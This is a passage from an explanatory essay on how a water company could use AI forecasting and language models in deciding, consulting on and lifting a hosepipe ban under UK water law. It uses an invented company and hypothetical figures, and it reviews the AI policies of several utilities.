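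AI could help by searching old representations for people the exceptions missed, and by finding contradictions in the draft. Affinity Water's notice seems to contain one. Its introduction exempts everyone on the Priority Services Register, a list of customers who need extra help, from all 11 bans, but its detailed table exempts only those who cannot safely use a watering can or bucket. A chatbot answering customers' questions would have to apply one reading, and a customer who relied on the wrong one might be prosecuted. A lawyer should fix the wording before the notice goes out.

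### The forecast and the options

In early July the invented company's reservoirs are 58% full. The software simulates 1,000 versions of the weather up to 31 October and counts how often storage falls below 25%, the level the drought plan treats as a serious shortage.

The Act allows the company to ban any combination of the 11 uses in all or part of its area. With six zones and the same rules in each affected zone, there are (2¹¹ − 1) × (2⁶ − 1) = 128,961 possible bans, not counting different start dates. Software can score them all, but the director needs a handful that differ in ways people care about.

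| Option | Chance of falling below 25% | People under a ban |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 18% | None |
| No ban, but more publicity and faster leak repairs | 14% | None |
| Ban in the two driest zones | 12% | 600,000 |
| Full ban from 13 August | 11% | 2 million |
| Full ban from 23 July | 9% | 2 million |

With 1,000 simulations, chance could shift each percentage by about two points either way. The comparison between options is more reliable if the software runs them all through the same simulated weather. More simulations would reduce the random error, but they wouldn't correct any errors in the model. It was trained on past summers, none of which had a July as dry as that of 2026, and the hydrologist should state this limitation when she signs the forecast.

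The software's most important assumption is that a full ban cuts demand by 5%. If customers save only 2%, the early ban leaves a risk of about 14%, no better than publicity and leak repairs without a ban. An optimiser would still rank the options, using whatever weights the company had given it for gardens, bills and the risk of shortage.

The word "may" in the Act sets a fairly low threshold, so an 18% risk probably meets it. Whether storage below 25% is "serious" is a matter of judgment.

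### From publication to a signed decision

Thames Water's notice listed the banned uses and 23 exceptions but gave no forecast, and section 76B did not require one. The invented company should also publish the range of results, the 5% assumption and the options it is considering. Otherwise customers can comment on the exceptions but would struggle to comment on whether the ban is necessary. Gardeners may have good evidence about how much water people actually save. Withholding this information would gain the company little, because after *Fish Legal*, customers can request environmental information from it.

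The director's note can be short. She might write that leak repairs cannot finish before September, that a ban in two zones would leave the main reservoir at risk, and that she prefers an early ban because a late one saves less water in the hottest weeks. She should also say what the representations changed, or why they changed nothing. A language model should draft the public notice only after she finishes the note. Tests with planted errors should already have shown whether she and the hydrologist notice a bad forecast.

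A customer could challenge the ban by judicial review. Someone prosecuted for using a hosepipe might also argue in her defence that the ban was invalid. In *Boddington v British Transport Police* (1998), the House of Lords allowed a man who had smoked on a train to make that kind of argument, although he lost. The signed note could therefore matter long after the ban ends.

### Knowing when to stop

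The Act requires a ban to have a start date but does not require an end date. Thames Water's ban runs "until further notice" and was still in force ten weeks after it began. Ireland's water utility, which operates under different law, lifted its nationwide ban early, in September 2026, after two months. The Irish Times' *Hosepipe ban lifted with ‘immediate effect’* (2026) reports that the utility cited more rainfall and efforts to reduce water use.

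The effect of a ban is hard to separate from the effect of the weather. The Environment Agency attributed England's relatively stable demand in late September to cooler temperatures and rain as well as the bans. Suppose daily demand at the invented company falls from 500 to 460 million litres, and the model estimates that the cooler weather alone would have reduced it to 475 million. On that estimate, the ban saved about 15 million litres a day, or 3%, and the director should rerun the forecast with that figure instead of the original 5%.

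A wet week is a poor reason to lift a ban if the reservoirs stay low. According to FarmingUK's *England's drought remains serious despite recent rainfall, officials warn* (2026), England in mid-November could expect to be out of drought by spring only if it got at least a fifth more rain than average over the following five months. But few people water their gardens in November, so low storage doesn't automatically justify keeping the ban either. At each review, the director should ask how much water the ban will still save.

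### When the director disagrees with the model

Suppose the software recommends a full ban from 23 July and the director decides against one. Under the Act, a company "may" impose a ban, so she is free to refuse, but she needs a reason that someone can check.

The director might know that a pipeline from a neighbouring company, which the model doesn't include, will reopen on 1 August. If the hydrologist adds the pipeline and the risk falls from 18% to 7%, the director has a strong reason not to impose a ban. She should record that reason and commit to deciding again if the pipeline is still closed on 1 August. If the risk fell only to 16%, she would need another argument. She could still prefer publicity and leak repairs because they restrict nobody, but she should then explain why she accepts a risk above the level in the plan. Wanting to avoid bad headlines before the company's annual meeting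 would be a poor reason.

Nobody can judge her decision by the outcome alone. If she accepts a 7% risk and storage falls below 25%, she may have been unlucky. The company would learn more by comparing forecasts and overrides, but droughts are rare, so this will take many years.

### Hundreds of representations in two days

In the last two days, 640 representations arrive. Gardeners send 520 of them, including 400 copies of a letter from a gardening society, and disabled customers send 120.

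At four minutes each, reading all 640 letters takes about 43 hours, so six employees could finish in little more than a day without having a language model summarise them. At this scale, software is more useful for sorting the letters. It can group the 400 copies, so that staff read the society's argument once and then look only for what individual members added, and it can put letters that mention a disability or a medical need first.

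One of those letters comes from a mother who cannot carry buckets and wants to fill a paddling pool for her children. If the invented company had copied Thames Water's exceptions, it would have to refuse her, because Thames Water exempts people with a physical impairment who are on its Priority Services Register from seven of the bans, but not from the ban on filling pools. Affinity Water's exception would cover her if she were on its register. Staff who read the summary "disabled customers ask for exemptions" would probably reply that exemptions already exist.

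The customer manager should take this letter to the director, who has to decide whether to widen the exception. Equality law may require her to consider the effect on disabled people, since the company is using a public power. If she widens it, the company must publish the change in two newspapers and on its website before it takes effect. If 30 letters reveal similar gaps and staff can't resolve them before midnight, she should postpone the ban by a few days unless the delay would seriously endanger supplies. In the invented forecast, waiting three weeks raises the risk from 9% to 11%, so three days would add very little risk.

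### A reservoir emergency

At nine in the morning, engineers find a crack in a dam and have to lower the reservoir at once, which could leave 80,000 people without water by evening.

A hosepipe ban is almost useless here, because it cannot start until two newspapers have published notice of it. Drought permits and orders won't help either. 6 Pump Court explains that a drought permit requires an exceptional shortage of rain, and that applying for a permit or an order involves notifying people and considering objections.

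The company can still act within hours by rerouting water, lowering pressure and sending tankers. Control software may reroute water and lower pressure within its operating limits, and can calculate which districts will run dry first. If some customers have to go without water, the incident manager must choose who, following priorities the board approved beforehand. AI can list customers on home dialysis who need a delivery, but a member of staff should phone them because the register may be out of date.

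The company can text everyone to ask them to stop using hosepipes, but the text must remain a request. A language model might easily write that a hosepipe ban is in force, because that statement is so common in messages about water shortages. The company would then be threatening people with prosecution for something lawful. The manager should read the text before it goes out, which takes less than a minute. She should also dictate her reasons as she works and have the company publish them within a few days. If the shortage continues, the director can start the ordinary procedure for a ban that same afternoon.

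### What utility AI policies leave out

Several utilities and sector bodies, mostly in the United States, have written rules for using AI. Charlotte Water in North Carolina involved its employees in its framework. Westerling (2026), in *WEFTEC 2026*, reports that the utility's director had described employees' worries about AI. A later Water Online column argued that the framework should next be tested in operations.

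Water Online's *AI Governance Policy Starter Template For Water And Wastewater Utilities* introduces a template that the company Trinnex prepared for the whole sector. The template offers guiding principles, questions for vendors, a five-step response for when something goes wrong, and three possible answers on whether to use a tool, depending on its risk. It starts from the observation that most AI reaches a utility inside software the utility already has, such as customer portals. The invented company's forecasting model could also arrive that way, in a routine update that the director never hears about.

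WaterISAC's *AI Risk Management Frameworks Offer Practical Starting Points for Water Utilities*, from the sector's security information centre, recommends that utilities list approved and prohibited uses, keep sensitive data out of unapproved tools, review AI features in vendors' products and document who is accountable. These rules are sensible, but they don't cover who holds the legal power, whom the company must hear, or how a customer can challenge the result. A company could follow them all and still impose an unlawful ban, for example by forgetting to publish the notice in newspapers or ignoring the mother's letter.

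Rules about human review don't fill this gap. Holland Board of Public Works, a utility in Michigan, reminds employees not to use AI to make decisions and requires human review of everything AI generates, according to the American Public Power Association. A strict reading of this policy would stop the director from relying on the forecast at all, while a loose one would let her approve a recommended ban after only proofreading the recommendation.

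The same policy is stricter than public law in one respect. It forbids employees to enter sensitive or personally identifiable information into generative AI, so staff would have to remove names and health details from disabled customers' letters before using a language model to sort them. With 120 such letters, it would be easier for staff to read and sort them themselves.

The omission is partly reasonable, since these policies deal mainly with security and everyday office use, and other rules cover a utility's legal duties. But an engineer who installs a forecasting tool will probably read the AI policy and not the Water Industry Act. Ofwat's AI plan may not correct this in England and Wales because, as Whittaker notes, it is not a full regulatory framework. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Policy Template* (2025), written for public agencies, at least covers contractors and systems that others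 run on an agency's behalf.

A utility could add a one-page form to its policy for staff to complete before they use AI in anything that restricts, charges or refuses a customer. They would write down which law gives the power, who may exercise it, who has a right to comment and by when, who will write the reasons, and where a customer can complain. AI could help fill it in. Sydney Water already has an assistant that guides staff through internal rules and regulatory requirements, according to Inside Water's *Sydney Water urges ethical AI adoption in digital utilities*. A similar tool could compare a draft ban with section 76B and warn the director that the second newspaper notice is missing.
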